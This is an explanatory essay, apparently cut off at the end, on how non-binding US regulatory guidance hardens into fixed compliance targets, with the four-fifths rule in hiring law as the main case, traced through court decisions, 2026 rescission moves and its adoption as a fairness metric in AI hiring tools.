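# How informal regulatory guidance hardens into rigid compliance targets for AI systems

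## What guidance is and how it comes to bind

Regulatory guidance consists of statements in which government agencies explain how they interpret the laws they administer and how they intend to use their powers. It includes bulletins, circulars, manuals, letters and FAQs, and nobody outside the agency is legally required to follow it. Many people follow it anyway, and some tests that officials offered as rough aids have hardened. A test hardens when people come to treat it as a fixed requirement or a sufficient defence, even though it was provisional or non-binding. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule in US hiring law, a 1978 rule of thumb about unequal selection rates that many employers came to treat as a pass mark. Hardening matters for AI because governments and companies have recently issued many provisional tests for AI systems, in guidance, statutes and company policies.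 These include voluntary risk frameworks and thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model.

### Rules and guidance

Most of the law on this subject is American, and it starts from the difference between guidance and a legislative rule. A legislative rule has the force of law. Firms must obey it, and the agency must follow it too until it repeals it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency making such a rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments from the public, explain the final version, and defend it in court if somebody sues. The law professor Thomas McGarity testified to the Senate that the great virtue of this procedure is that the affected public takes a direct part in making policy.

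The Administrative Procedure Act exempts two kinds of guidance from notice-and-comment rulemaking: general statements of policy, which tell the public how an agency proposes to use a discretionary power, and interpretative rules, which give the agency's reading of a statute or of its own rules. In return, the agency should keep an open mind and fairly consider a firm's proposal to do things differently. Whether this applies to interpretative rules is unsettled. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) notes that some courts expect the same flexibility as for policy statements, but more courts have let agencies apply interpretative rules as rigidly as legislative rules.

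Agencies like guidance because they can issue it quickly, revise it as they learn, and skip public comment. Parrillo cites estimates that an agency's pages of guidance outnumber its pages of regulation by a factor of twenty, forty or even two hundred. Firms want guidance too, so they can learn what officials think before they spend money.

Slow rulemaking, which administrative lawyers call ossification, also pushes agencies toward guidance. McGarity, in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), argued that added procedures, required analyses and outside review had slowed rulemaking so much that agencies were looking for less participatory ways around it. He returned to the point in *The human cost of regulatory ossification*, a post for the Center for Progressive Reform. Scholars still dispute how severe ossification is. Yackee and Yackee (2012) remarked that prominent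 scholars had embraced the thesis before anyone had seriously tested it empirically. The delay is also hard to measure, because agencies may spend years drafting a rule before they publish the proposal.

People also say that a test has "ossified" when a rough figure has become a requirement, which is different from a rulemaking procedure becoming too slow. The two may well be connected, because when rules are hard to make, agencies write more guidance, so there is more guidance that can harden. "Hardening" is the better word for what happens to a test because it keeps the two meanings apart.

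### When a court treats guidance as binding

A company that thinks an agency has presented a rule as guidance can challenge it in court, as in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Under 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, power plants and other sources of pollution need operating permits, which states issue and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block. A 1992 EPA rule called for "periodic monitoring" in a permit where the underlying emission standard had no regular testing of its own. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance paper that went further. States were to judge whether existing monitoring was sufficient and add more if it wasn't, even where a standard already called for regular tests.

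EPA issued the paper without notice and comment. It argued that the court could not review the paper because it was not binding, and cited a closing paragraph that disclaimed any legal effect. The judges dismissed the disclaimer as "boilerplate" that EPA had attached to all its guidance since 1991, and looked at how the agency used the paper. They considered a document binding "for all practical purposes" if the agency acts as though it controls decisions in the field, treats it like a legislative rule, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state officials to believe that permits will be rejected unless they follow it. State officials relying on the paper were already insisting on instruments that measure smoke continuously, although the standard called for a trained observer to look at the plume. The court concluded that EPA had in effect amended its 1992 rule without the required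 procedure and, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, set the guidance aside.

In practice, the opinion is only a modest check on agencies, though it reads like a strong one. Very little guidance ever gets to court. When it does, Parrillo finds, judges mostly look for mandatory words ("shall" where "may" would do) and rarely investigate how officials apply the document. He found only one appellate decision that clearly rested on rigid application alone. In response, staff at the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now vet drafts to keep such words out. Courts can therefore catch careless wording but will mostly miss the pressure from guidance that avoids mandatory words.

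### Why firms follow what they could lawfully ignore

To study that pressure, Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each, across eight areas of federal regulation. About a quarter were serving career officials, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from unions and advocacy groups. He found them by referral, starting with contacts at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, and asking each person for more names. This method suits a subject that nobody had studied systematically, but the results are the accounts of well-connected insiders, 58 of whom had left government for other jobs, and they include no measured rate of compliance. The accounts deserve more weight where industry lawyers and their critics describe the same thing, as they often do in the study.

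The pressure to follow guidance is strongest when a company needs an agency's approval in advance. A drug maker cannot sell a drug until the FDA agrees that it is safe and effective, and the studies for an application can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A former senior FDA official gave Parrillo two rules for getting approval: "first, find out what FDA wants", and "second, do it and don't argue." According to a trade association official, companies follow even draft guidance almost without exception. Delay can create as much pressure as refusal. Carmakers do whatever the EPA's emissions office wants because a late certificate can make them miss a model year, whereas a pulp mill renewing its permit can argue because the old permit stays in force while it waits. Pesticide makers defer to the EPA before a product is registered but can politely decline its requests afterwards.

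Continuous inspection works more slowly. Examiners visit a bank every year or so, and the largest banks have them on site all year. There are too many rules for any bank to follow perfectly, so it needs examiners who will treat its mistakes as made in good faith. A former Federal Reserve official who advises banks said that a client should never answer an examiner with "it was only guidance". One examiner faulted a bank based on an article he had written in the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank gave in.

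Inside the firm, decisions about guidance often fall to compliance officers and regulatory affairs staff, many of them not lawyers, whose work depends on good relations with the agency. Unlike lawyers, who distinguish a rule from a suggestion, compliance staff want to know what they have to do. The general counsel of one Fortune 500 company could not recall anyone ever asking her whether the firm could decline to follow guidance.

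The last pressure is the cost of enforcement, which Parrillo breaks into parts that fit in one line of arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that the agency notices a departure and opens a case, *C* the cost of the case however it ends, *q* the chance that it ends in a finding of violation, and *S* the sanction. Departing from the guidance pays only if the gain is larger than

*p* × (*C* + *q* × *S*).

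The legal status of guidance mainly affects *q*, because a firm with a good argument that it broke no law is less likely to lose. The other terms hardly change. In a hypothetical example, a firm that departs from guidance faces an even chance of a case, which would cost $5 million to fight and carry a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million sanction. The departure has to be worth more than $7.5 million, even though the firm would probably win. In health care, the sanction can be exclusion from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which can close a hospital. Firms in that position tend to settle, so no judge reviews the agency's reading of the law.

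For the same reasons, firms depart from guidance where the pressures to follow it are weak. Parrillo gives four examples. Outside large companies, employers largely disregard guidance from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which approves nothing in advance, can inspect an average workplace about once a century, and often fines a few thousand dollars. Guidance from the consumer protection side of the Federal Trade Commission does little to change behaviour. Nonbank lenders and debt collectors care less than banks do about guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and one interviewee said some of them hope the agency will never find them. The fourth example is landowners who fill wetlands without asking whether they need a permit. Even a bank may hold out if enough money is at stake. One interviewee thought a $10 million or $20 million business line was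 not worth a quarrel with a regulator, but a $100 million line might be.

Scholars also disagree about whether agencies mean to coerce anybody. Robert Anthony, whose 1992 article shaped much of the American debate, thought that they often did and that they hid it behind disclaimers. Parrillo thinks this is mostly wrong, because the pressures come from Congress's statutes and operate whatever officials intend. Officials often refuse exceptions because a firm allowed to depart from guidance gains an advantage, and its rivals then demand the same treatment or complain of favouritism. Exceptions also take staff time to weigh and explain. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a note in the *Yale Law Journal* on three federal agencies, adds that guidance has to bind an agency's own staff to some degree to keep their decisions consistent. Parrillo does blame officials in one case, when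 they refuse exceptions simply because they are sure the guidance is right, and he argues that they should then make a rule.

Guidance can also attract firms without pressuring them. If an agency suggests that some conduct is a low priority for enforcement, or will be accepted in a permit application, firms readily adopt it because it gives them latitude. The people the law was meant to protect seldom take part in the individual proceedings where someone might argue for stricter treatment, so a test may harden unopposed into a safe harbor (a condition that protects whoever meets it).

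Only four interviewees gave judicial deference as a reason to follow guidance, though judges at the time often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) found no consistent link between agencies' success in court and the deference regime in force. Banks that needed their examiners' goodwill before 2024 probably need it just as much now, though this is an inference because the interviews predate the doctrine's end.

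### Courts that defer to employers' own routines

Regulated organisations, as well as agencies, can create a test that hardens. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed job discrimination in broad terms without spelling out how to comply. In her book *Working Law* (2016), she argues that such ambiguity leaves managers to shape what the law means from day to day. Managers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures and formal evaluations. As these spread, first personnel managers, then lawyers and eventually judges came to see them as compliance. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, in which the law comes to take its content from the organisations it regulates.

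Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the opinion used the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence that no discrimination had occurred, without examining whether it worked. Deference grew over the period. Using the same opinions, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred. This pattern was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees somewhat more.

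One of their cases, *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), involved both kinds of text. An employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's complaint procedure required her to report first to that supervisor and did not promise protection from retaliation, contrary to guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces the law against workplace discrimination. The court set the guidance aside as non-binding and, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do," accepted the company's policy as a defence.

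The statistical models control for the type of claim, the court, the year and the judge's politics, among other things, but they cannot rule out that a judge decided for the employer first and then cited the policy as one more reason. However, the study probably understates how often judges defer, because it did not count a case as deference if the judge applied even minimal scrutiny.

### Goodhart's law

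Once a test has hardened into a compliance target, it may stop measuring what it was chosen to measure. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

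The mechanism depends on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what the regulator cares about. A proxy is informative as long as the two naturally move together. Attaching a penalty or reward to the proxy gives firms a reason to move it directly by the cheapest means, which can improve the figure without changing the underlying thing. Edelman's grievance procedures are an example. When an employer set one up unprompted, it was perhaps evidence that the employer took care, but once lawyers recommended the procedure as protection, careless employers adopted it too, making it weaker evidence.

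How much a measure loses its value as a target depends on how easily people can change it without changing what it is meant to track. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which compliance agreements holding employers accountable for concrete hiring and promotion goals increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. Guidance can therefore harden into a fixed figure without the distortion Goodhart's law describes, if firms can meet the figure only by doing what it is meant to encourage, though the figure may still be crude.

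### Six signs of hardening

Guidance hardens gradually, and a test may harden in one respect while staying flexible in another. Readers can check the record of a particular figure or text for six signs of hardening.

1. The caveat drops out. Officials wrote "generally" or "may", or said that the test only shows where to look, and later users repeat the test without the qualification.
2. Meeting the figure counts as enough. Firms, auditors or judges stop asking further questions once the number is on the right side, whether or not any law makes it a safe harbor.
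3. Missing the figure counts as a violation. The inquiry that the test was supposed to start never takes place, or its result is a foregone conclusion.
4. People tune their practice to the figure. Results bunch just on the safe side of the line, or firms rearrange what they measure. This sign is hard to prove, since a firm that changed its conduct for good reasons can produce the same numbers.
5. The figure turns up in instruments for which nobody chose it, such as contracts, software or the laws of another jurisdiction. A legislature may of course adopt a figure on purpose and after debate, so it matters whether anyone looked again at the reasons for it.
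6. The figure outlives its evidence or its withdrawal. The research behind it goes out of date, or the agency takes the document back, and people carry on using the number.

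## The four-fifths rule in US hiring law

The four-fifths rule, which four US agencies adopted as guidance in 1978, has had longer to harden than most tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group and the employer cannot adequately justify it. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and neither requirement had much to do with performing the jobs well. The Court did not say how large a difference between groups a worker had to show. Almost any test or interview produces some difference, so the agencies' investigators needed a way to decide which ones to pursue.

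### A compromise made in California

California adopted an 80% threshold before the federal government did. Dan Biddle, a consultant on employment testing, traces it in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005) to a panel of 32 professionals convened by the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. The state published their guidelines in October 1972. By Biddle's account, some members wanted to flag any group hired at less than 90% of the top group's rate, others preferred 70%, and they compromised on 80%. A negotiated threshold can still be a sensible way to decide where to look first, but there is no study to justify choosing 80% over 75%.

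The Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted the four-fifths ratio in 1976, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) kept its own older guidelines, so employers had two sets of federal advice about the same tests. In August 1978 all four agencies adopted a single text, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Uniform Guidelines are guidance, although their place in the Code of Federal Regulations makes them look like a legislative rule. Title VII lets the EEOC make only procedural rules, so its views on what counts as discrimination do not have the force of law. Judges still gave those views weight, and in *Griggs* the Supreme Court had said that the EEOC's earlier testing guidelines deserved "great deference".

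The four-fifths rule is in paragraph 4(D). It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the ratio is below 0.8, the agencies "will generally" regard it as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a disparity large enough to need explaining. If it is above 0.8, they generally will not. The agencies then wrote exceptions in both directions:

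- A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying.
- A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of minority or female applicants.
- Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, investigators may look at a longer period, or at the results of the same procedure elsewhere.

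An employer that kept no records could face an inference of adverse impact if a group was underrepresented in the job.

In March 1979 the agencies added a long set of explanations, the EEOC's *Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). They called the ratio a "rule of thumb" that was "not intended as a legal definition" but was a practical way to keep investigators' attention on serious discrepancies. One question was whether the rule meant the government would tolerate up to 20% discrimination. The agencies answered no, because the ratio concerned only whether there was adverse impact and did not settle whether anyone had broken the law.

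That last point depends on how a disparate-impact case works. Congress wrote the procedure into Title VII in 1991, and it has three steps.

1. The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

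The impact ratio is evidence only at the first step of a disparate-impact case, where the plaintiff must show that a test disproportionately excludes a protected group. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 still wins if it shows that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff cannot identify an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

The Guidelines nevertheless placed a heavy burden on employers that fell below the line. Under paragraph 3(A), a procedure with adverse impact was discriminatory unless the employer had validated it with a study showing that it measured or predicted job performance. Validation can be slow and expensive. Section 6 let employers instead switch to a different procedure that eliminated the adverse impact. An employer with a ratio of 0.78 could therefore pay for a study or find a way to raise the ratio to 0.81.

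### What the ratio picks up and what it misses

The ratio does not account for how many people applied, so a single hiring decision can move a small firm across the threshold. Suppose a firm hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold. If the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.89.

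The usual check is to compare the gap with its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if both groups had the same underlying rate. With *p* as the overall selection rate and *n*₁ and *n*₂ as the sizes of the two groups, the standard error is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ).

Here *p* is 17/40, or 0.425, so the standard error is about 0.156. The gap is 0.15, or roughly one standard error. By convention, a gap must be about two standard errors to count as statistically significant, so these figures are weak evidence of a real difference.

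An employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.84, which passes. The gap of 0.08 between the two hiring rates is more than 11 times its standard error of 0.007, so chance is not a believable explanation. If women had been hired at the same rate as men, 800 more of them would have jobs. The agencies had this sort of case in mind when they wrote that smaller differences may still be adverse impact, but an employer who remembers only the four-fifths threshold would not investigate further.

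The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. An employer that selects 980 of 1,000 men and 940 of 1,000 women has an impact ratio of 0.96, but it rejects women three times as often as men. The table below adds the ratio of the two rejection rates, with the lower rate divided by the higher.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates | Gap in standard errors |
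|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 980 of 1,000 | 940 of 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.8 |

The third and fourth rows are opposites because the four-fifths rule allows a gap of up to a fifth of the highest rate. When the top group succeeds 98% of the time, the other group can trail by more than 19 percentage points and still pass, but when the top group succeeds 2% of the time, the allowed gap is less than half a point. The rule is therefore lenient where nearly everyone gets through, as with a drug test or a minimum qualification, and strict for a job with hundreds of applicants per vacancy.

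In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (2006), Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Fred Switzer used simulations to show that the rule often flags adverse impact in samples drawn from groups with identical true selection rates. They found that also requiring statistical significance removes many of these false alarms. Anyone can reproduce the effect with the binomial distribution. If men and women each have a 50% chance of being hired and 20 of each apply, women will fall below four-fifths of the men's rate in about 23% of hiring rounds, and men will fall below four-fifths of the women's rate in another 23%. With 200 applicants of each sex, women fall below the line in only one or two rounds in a hundred. But if the chance of being hired is 5%, women fall below it in about 30% of rounds, even with 200 applicants of each sex.

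Significance tests have the reverse weakness, because in large samples they can flag very small differences. If an employer hires 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the gap exceeds four standard errors, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.98. This is presumably why the agencies wanted a small difference to matter in practical terms too. Paragraph 4(D) reads as if its drafters knew that no single number is enough to judge adverse impact.

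### How judges used the ratio

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable under Title VII for one step of a selection process even if the process as a whole satisfied the four-fifths rule. Connecticut used a written exam as the first hurdle for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, against about 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that, over the whole process, their promotion rate was about 1.7 times that of white candidates. It argued that this "bottom line" was a defence. The Guidelines gave it some support, because they said the agencies would not usually take enforcement action over one component if the overall process had no adverse impact. Five justices rejected the defence because Title VII protects individuals, and the people who failed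 the exam had lost their chance of promotion regardless of how many other Black candidates were promoted. The agencies' policy on when to bring cases did not limit what a worker could claim in court.

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) concerned a bank that left promotions to supervisors' judgement. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for four justices that the four-fifths test had drawn criticism on technical grounds and had been no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". She declined to replace it with a fixed number of standard deviations. Instead, the worker had to show a disparity large enough to suggest that the practice had caused it.

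The appeals courts mostly followed that approach. *Stout v. Potter* (2002) concerned postal inspectors who applied for promotion. Six of the 38 applicants were women, and the screening panel picked 15 people to interview, two of them women. The selection rate was 33% for women and 41% for men, a ratio of 0.82. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim without relying on the ratio because it thought a pool with only six women was too small to support a conclusion.

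In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court came closest to treating the four-fifths figure as a fixed standard. New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams for promotion to fire lieutenant and captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. On the lieutenant's exam, the ratios to the white pass rate were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. City officials feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the pass rates fell "well below the 80-percent standard set by the EEOC". His sentence used the stronger word "standard" instead of "rule of thumb" and left out the qualifications.

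But Kennedy used the figure only to establish a prima facie case against the city, meaning enough evidence at the first step to make the employer answer. He held that this fell far short of justifying what the city had done. An employer that takes a race-based decision to avoid disparate-impact liability needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable. New Haven had none, because the exams were job related and nobody had shown an equally valid alternative. The Court ruled against the city because its officials had acted as though missing the figure were itself a violation.

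In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the city argued in its defence that its drug test met the four-fifths rule. The Boston police tested officers' hair for cocaine, and over eight years about 1.3% of tests on Black officers and cadets came back positive, against about 0.3% for white ones. Black officers and cadets therefore tested positive about four times as often, but the ratio of the pass rates, 98.7% and 99.7%, was 0.99. A trial judge ruled for the department. The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, reversed, holding that a statistically significant difference was enough for the first step of a disparate impact case even if the test met the four-fifths rule. It also refused to require practical significance, although the Guidelines mention it. In a second appeal two years later, the same court accepted that the test was job related, which left only the third step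 in dispute.

The four-fifths ratio has hardened less in case law than its reputation suggests. Appeals judges repeated the agencies' caveat and decided cases on other evidence. Outside court, employers face the incentives that Parrillo's interviewees described for guidance generally. A personnel manager who wants to avoid an investigation cares mostly about where investigators will look.

### Whether following the Guidelines protected anyone

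Section 713(b) of Title VII gives employers a safe harbor. An employer is not liable if it proves that it acted in good faith and that it followed and relied on a "written interpretation or opinion" of the EEOC, even if the agency later withdraws the interpretation or a court finds it invalid. This is much stronger protection than American law usually offers, where a firm that follows guidance can still lose to a private plaintiff.

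But the EEOC's own procedural rules limit the defence to formal opinion letters, certain findings of no reasonable cause, and material that the Commission publishes in the Federal Register and specifically designates as a written interpretation. Its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action include a section making that designation, but the Uniform Guidelines do not.

Even if a court overlooked this, an employer with a ratio of 0.84 would have trouble showing "conformity", because the agencies never promised that a ratio above 0.8 would be lawful. They wrote that they would generally not treat such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but they reserved the right to do so when the difference was significant. The four-fifths rule was therefore a safe harbor only by common belief, and *Teal* and *Jones* show that this belief gave employers little protection once a private plaintiff sued.

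Validation offered firmer protection. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) calls it a safe harbor but explains that the defence comes from the statute and that the Guidelines supplied an accepted way to prove it. A careful study done to the agencies' specifications could persuade a judge that a test was job related, but the other side could still attack that evidence.

The affirmative action guidelines did carry the full defence, but the EEOC rescinded them on June 29, 2026, with effect from July 6. Employers can no longer plead good-faith reliance on them, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Section 713(b) should still cover what an employer did before that date. Law firms disagree about how much the change matters. Venable describes the guidelines as a framework that employers had relied on for almost 50 years, while Seyfarth's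 *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) expects little effect because very few employers used them.

### The 2026 opinion against the Guidelines

The federal government is now dismantling the Uniform Guidelines, which it wrote in 1978. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The order objected that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups, wording that the Justice Department repeated in June 2026. The guidelines are less strict than that description, which would fit a test that had completely hardened. They allow exceptions on both sides of the four-fifths line and give employers a chance to justify their practices.

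An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the Commission had been applying them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on June 9, 2026. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), signed by T. Elliot Gaiser and Joshua Craddock, the office concluded that the EEOC's reading was unconstitutional. Agencies by custom treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts do not have to.

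Gaiser and Craddock start from the claim that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. If unequal numbers alone can bring liability, an employer can either defend its practice at great expense or change the numbers. Changing them on purpose means making decisions because of race, which is intentional discrimination, and Gaiser and Craddock think this holds even for a neutral-looking change if the motive is racial balance. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race and from pressing private employers to do so. Unless courts confine it tightly, they write, disparate-impact liability "structurally compels the very racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids".

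They do not propose to strike the provisions from Title VII. Instead they read them as a way of detecting practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination, and they add three limits:

- The employer need only show that its practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job related.
- The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must plausibly allege this from the start.
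- The worker must identify an alternative that is just as effective, including in cost, and has less impact.

In Part IV of the opinion, on validation, Gaiser and Craddock count 34, 19 or 25 items of documentation that the Guidelines label "essential", depending on the type of validation study. They object that employers have to work out which part of their process caused a disparity, when the statute gives that job to the worker. They also point out that, although the Guidelines require no validation where there is no adverse impact, an employer often cannot know whether there is any until it has sorted its results by race and sex.

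The opinion does not mention the four-fifths ratio, but the argument applies to the ratio more directly than to most of what the opinion criticizes, because the agencies generally began to ask for validation when the ratio fell below 0.8. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with the added problem that the easiest way for an employer to raise its ratio may be illegal.

Gaiser and Craddock cite no data on how often employers actually do this. They rely on *Ricci* and on warnings from the Supreme Court, such as the one in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), where the majority feared that employers sued over raw workforce statistics would have no practicable option except quotas. *Ricci* is a real example, though an awkward one for both sides. New Haven did what the opinion predicts, but the Court ruled against the city under Title VII as it stood, so the law already gave some protection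 against this kind of balancing. Employers were still caught between two kinds of lawsuit, as Justice Antonin Scalia complained at the time.

Defenders of the Guidelines reply that validation pushes employers toward merit. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), whose members design and study hiring tests, made this case in December 2025, before the opinion appeared. A validated test measures abilities that predict performance, and SIOP (2025) warned that without a common framework, "merit" can become whatever an individual manager believes it to be. On this view, an employer with a low ratio can look for a better test, rather than having to choose between litigation and quotas. SIOP also says that well-designed and validated procedures can raise productivity by 20–50%. That figure supports good testing in general, but it does not show that employers would stop validating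 without the Guidelines.

Psychologists are also divided about the Uniform Guidelines. Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks argued in *The Uniform Guidelines Are a Detriment to the Field of Personnel Selection* (2011) that the technical standards had fallen behind the research, particularly the evidence that a test valid in one workplace is usually valid for similar jobs elsewhere. Their case for withdrawing the guidelines does not depend on the constitutional argument.

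Reading "business necessity" to include whatever is convenient or helpful is also hard to square with the history of Title VII. In *Griggs*, the Court wrote that the absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem a practice that works as a built-in headwind against a group. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it declared that it meant to restore the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Gaiser and Craddock answer that courts must choose a reading that keeps the statute constitutional, and they cite Supreme Court decisions that narrowed comparable laws in the same way, including a 2026 voting-rights case, *Louisiana v. Callais*. The present Court may well agree with them, but until it does, workers can still sue under the ordinary reading.

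### A rescission in pieces

Agencies acted on the opinion quickly, but not all at once. The Office of Personnel Management, which took over federal hiring from the Civil Service Commission, removed the Guidelines from its regulations. OPM cited the June opinion as its reason, and it still requires federal hiring practices to be job related. The change took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, and has little effect on private employers.

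In the regulatory agenda it released in July, the EEOC proposed to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, in November 2026, effective January 2027. It listed this as a final action that did not first need a proposal for public comment. The record-keeping requirements are on a slower track that does need one. Seyfarth's lawyers noted that the Commission had given almost no reason for the rescission except that the Guidelines predate the 1991 amendments, and they saw no explanation for treating the two parts so differently. The exemption of interpretive rules from notice and comment may explain the difference, since it usually covers withdrawing such rules as well as issuing them, although the EEOC and its partners did take public comments on the Guidelines in 1978.

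Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Commission had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. On October 28 the commissioners voted to withdraw a separate document, the 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. By early December 2026 the November date had passed, the EEOC had announced no vote on the Uniform Guidelines, and the four-fifths rule was still in its regulations.

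The Commission is split. According to Seyfarth, when Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal defended collecting demographic data for impact analyses and validation studies, Lucas cited the June opinion in reply and said a future proposal would deal with those issues. On June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional, White House regulatory staff renewed the paperwork approval for the Guidelines' record-keeping rules without change until June 2029, as DirectEmployers (2026) noted. Nobody had commented during the 60-day comment period.

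The EEOC acknowledges in its agenda entry that rescinding the Guidelines would not affect how other agencies apply them. The Labor Department's version, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still in the eCFR in June 2026. Disparate-impact liability is in the statute, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims. The National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records, because judges may continue to find the old principles persuasive even if the Guidelines are rescinded.

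Something similar could happen to the ratio. Employers have used 0.8 for almost half a century, and New York City's audit rules for hiring software and many fairness tools also use impact ratios. All of these uses can continue without the EEOC's permission. But the Commission can withdraw the paragraph that explains when a ratio above 0.8 is still a problem and when a ratio below it is not. People would then still be using the number without the official text that qualified it, and an employer or software vendor who wanted to know what 0.8 was supposed to mean would have to consult a withdrawn document.

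## The four-fifths rule inside AI hiring tools and audits

Software developers were turning the four-fifths ratio into a pass mark while appeals judges were treating it as a rough guide. Many employers now screen applicants with machine-learning models, which learn from past data how to score résumés, questionnaires or recorded interviews. Developers looked to the law for a way to test these models for discrimination, and the ratio was the easiest part to program.

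### How a legal screen became a software metric

In 2015 the computer scientists Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and three colleagues published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which reduced disparate impact to a formula. On their definition, a data set has disparate impact if

Pr(YES | minority group) / Pr(YES | majority group) ≤ 0.8,

where each Pr is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, such as a job offer. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, worked out what has to change in the agencies' 1978 text to arrive at this formula. They found five changes:

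1. The enforcement agencies drop out. The 1978 text described what those agencies would generally regard as evidence, whereas under the formula a low ratio simply is disparate impact.
2. Hiring and promotion become any favourable outcome, including a loan or bail.
3. Race, sex and ethnic groups, which the agencies compared one by one, become any characteristic with two values.
4. The comparison group is no longer the one selected most often but the majority group.
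5. The rows in the data set become the relevant population. In court, the two sides may spend months arguing over which applicants or residents belong in the comparison.

The first change does the most damage because it removes the employer's chance to justify its practice and the check on whether the numbers are large enough to be meaningful. The fourth change causes a subtler problem. If a minority group is selected at a higher rate than the majority, the ratio rises above 1 and the formula shows no disparity, although the 1978 text calls for comparing the majority's rate with that group's.

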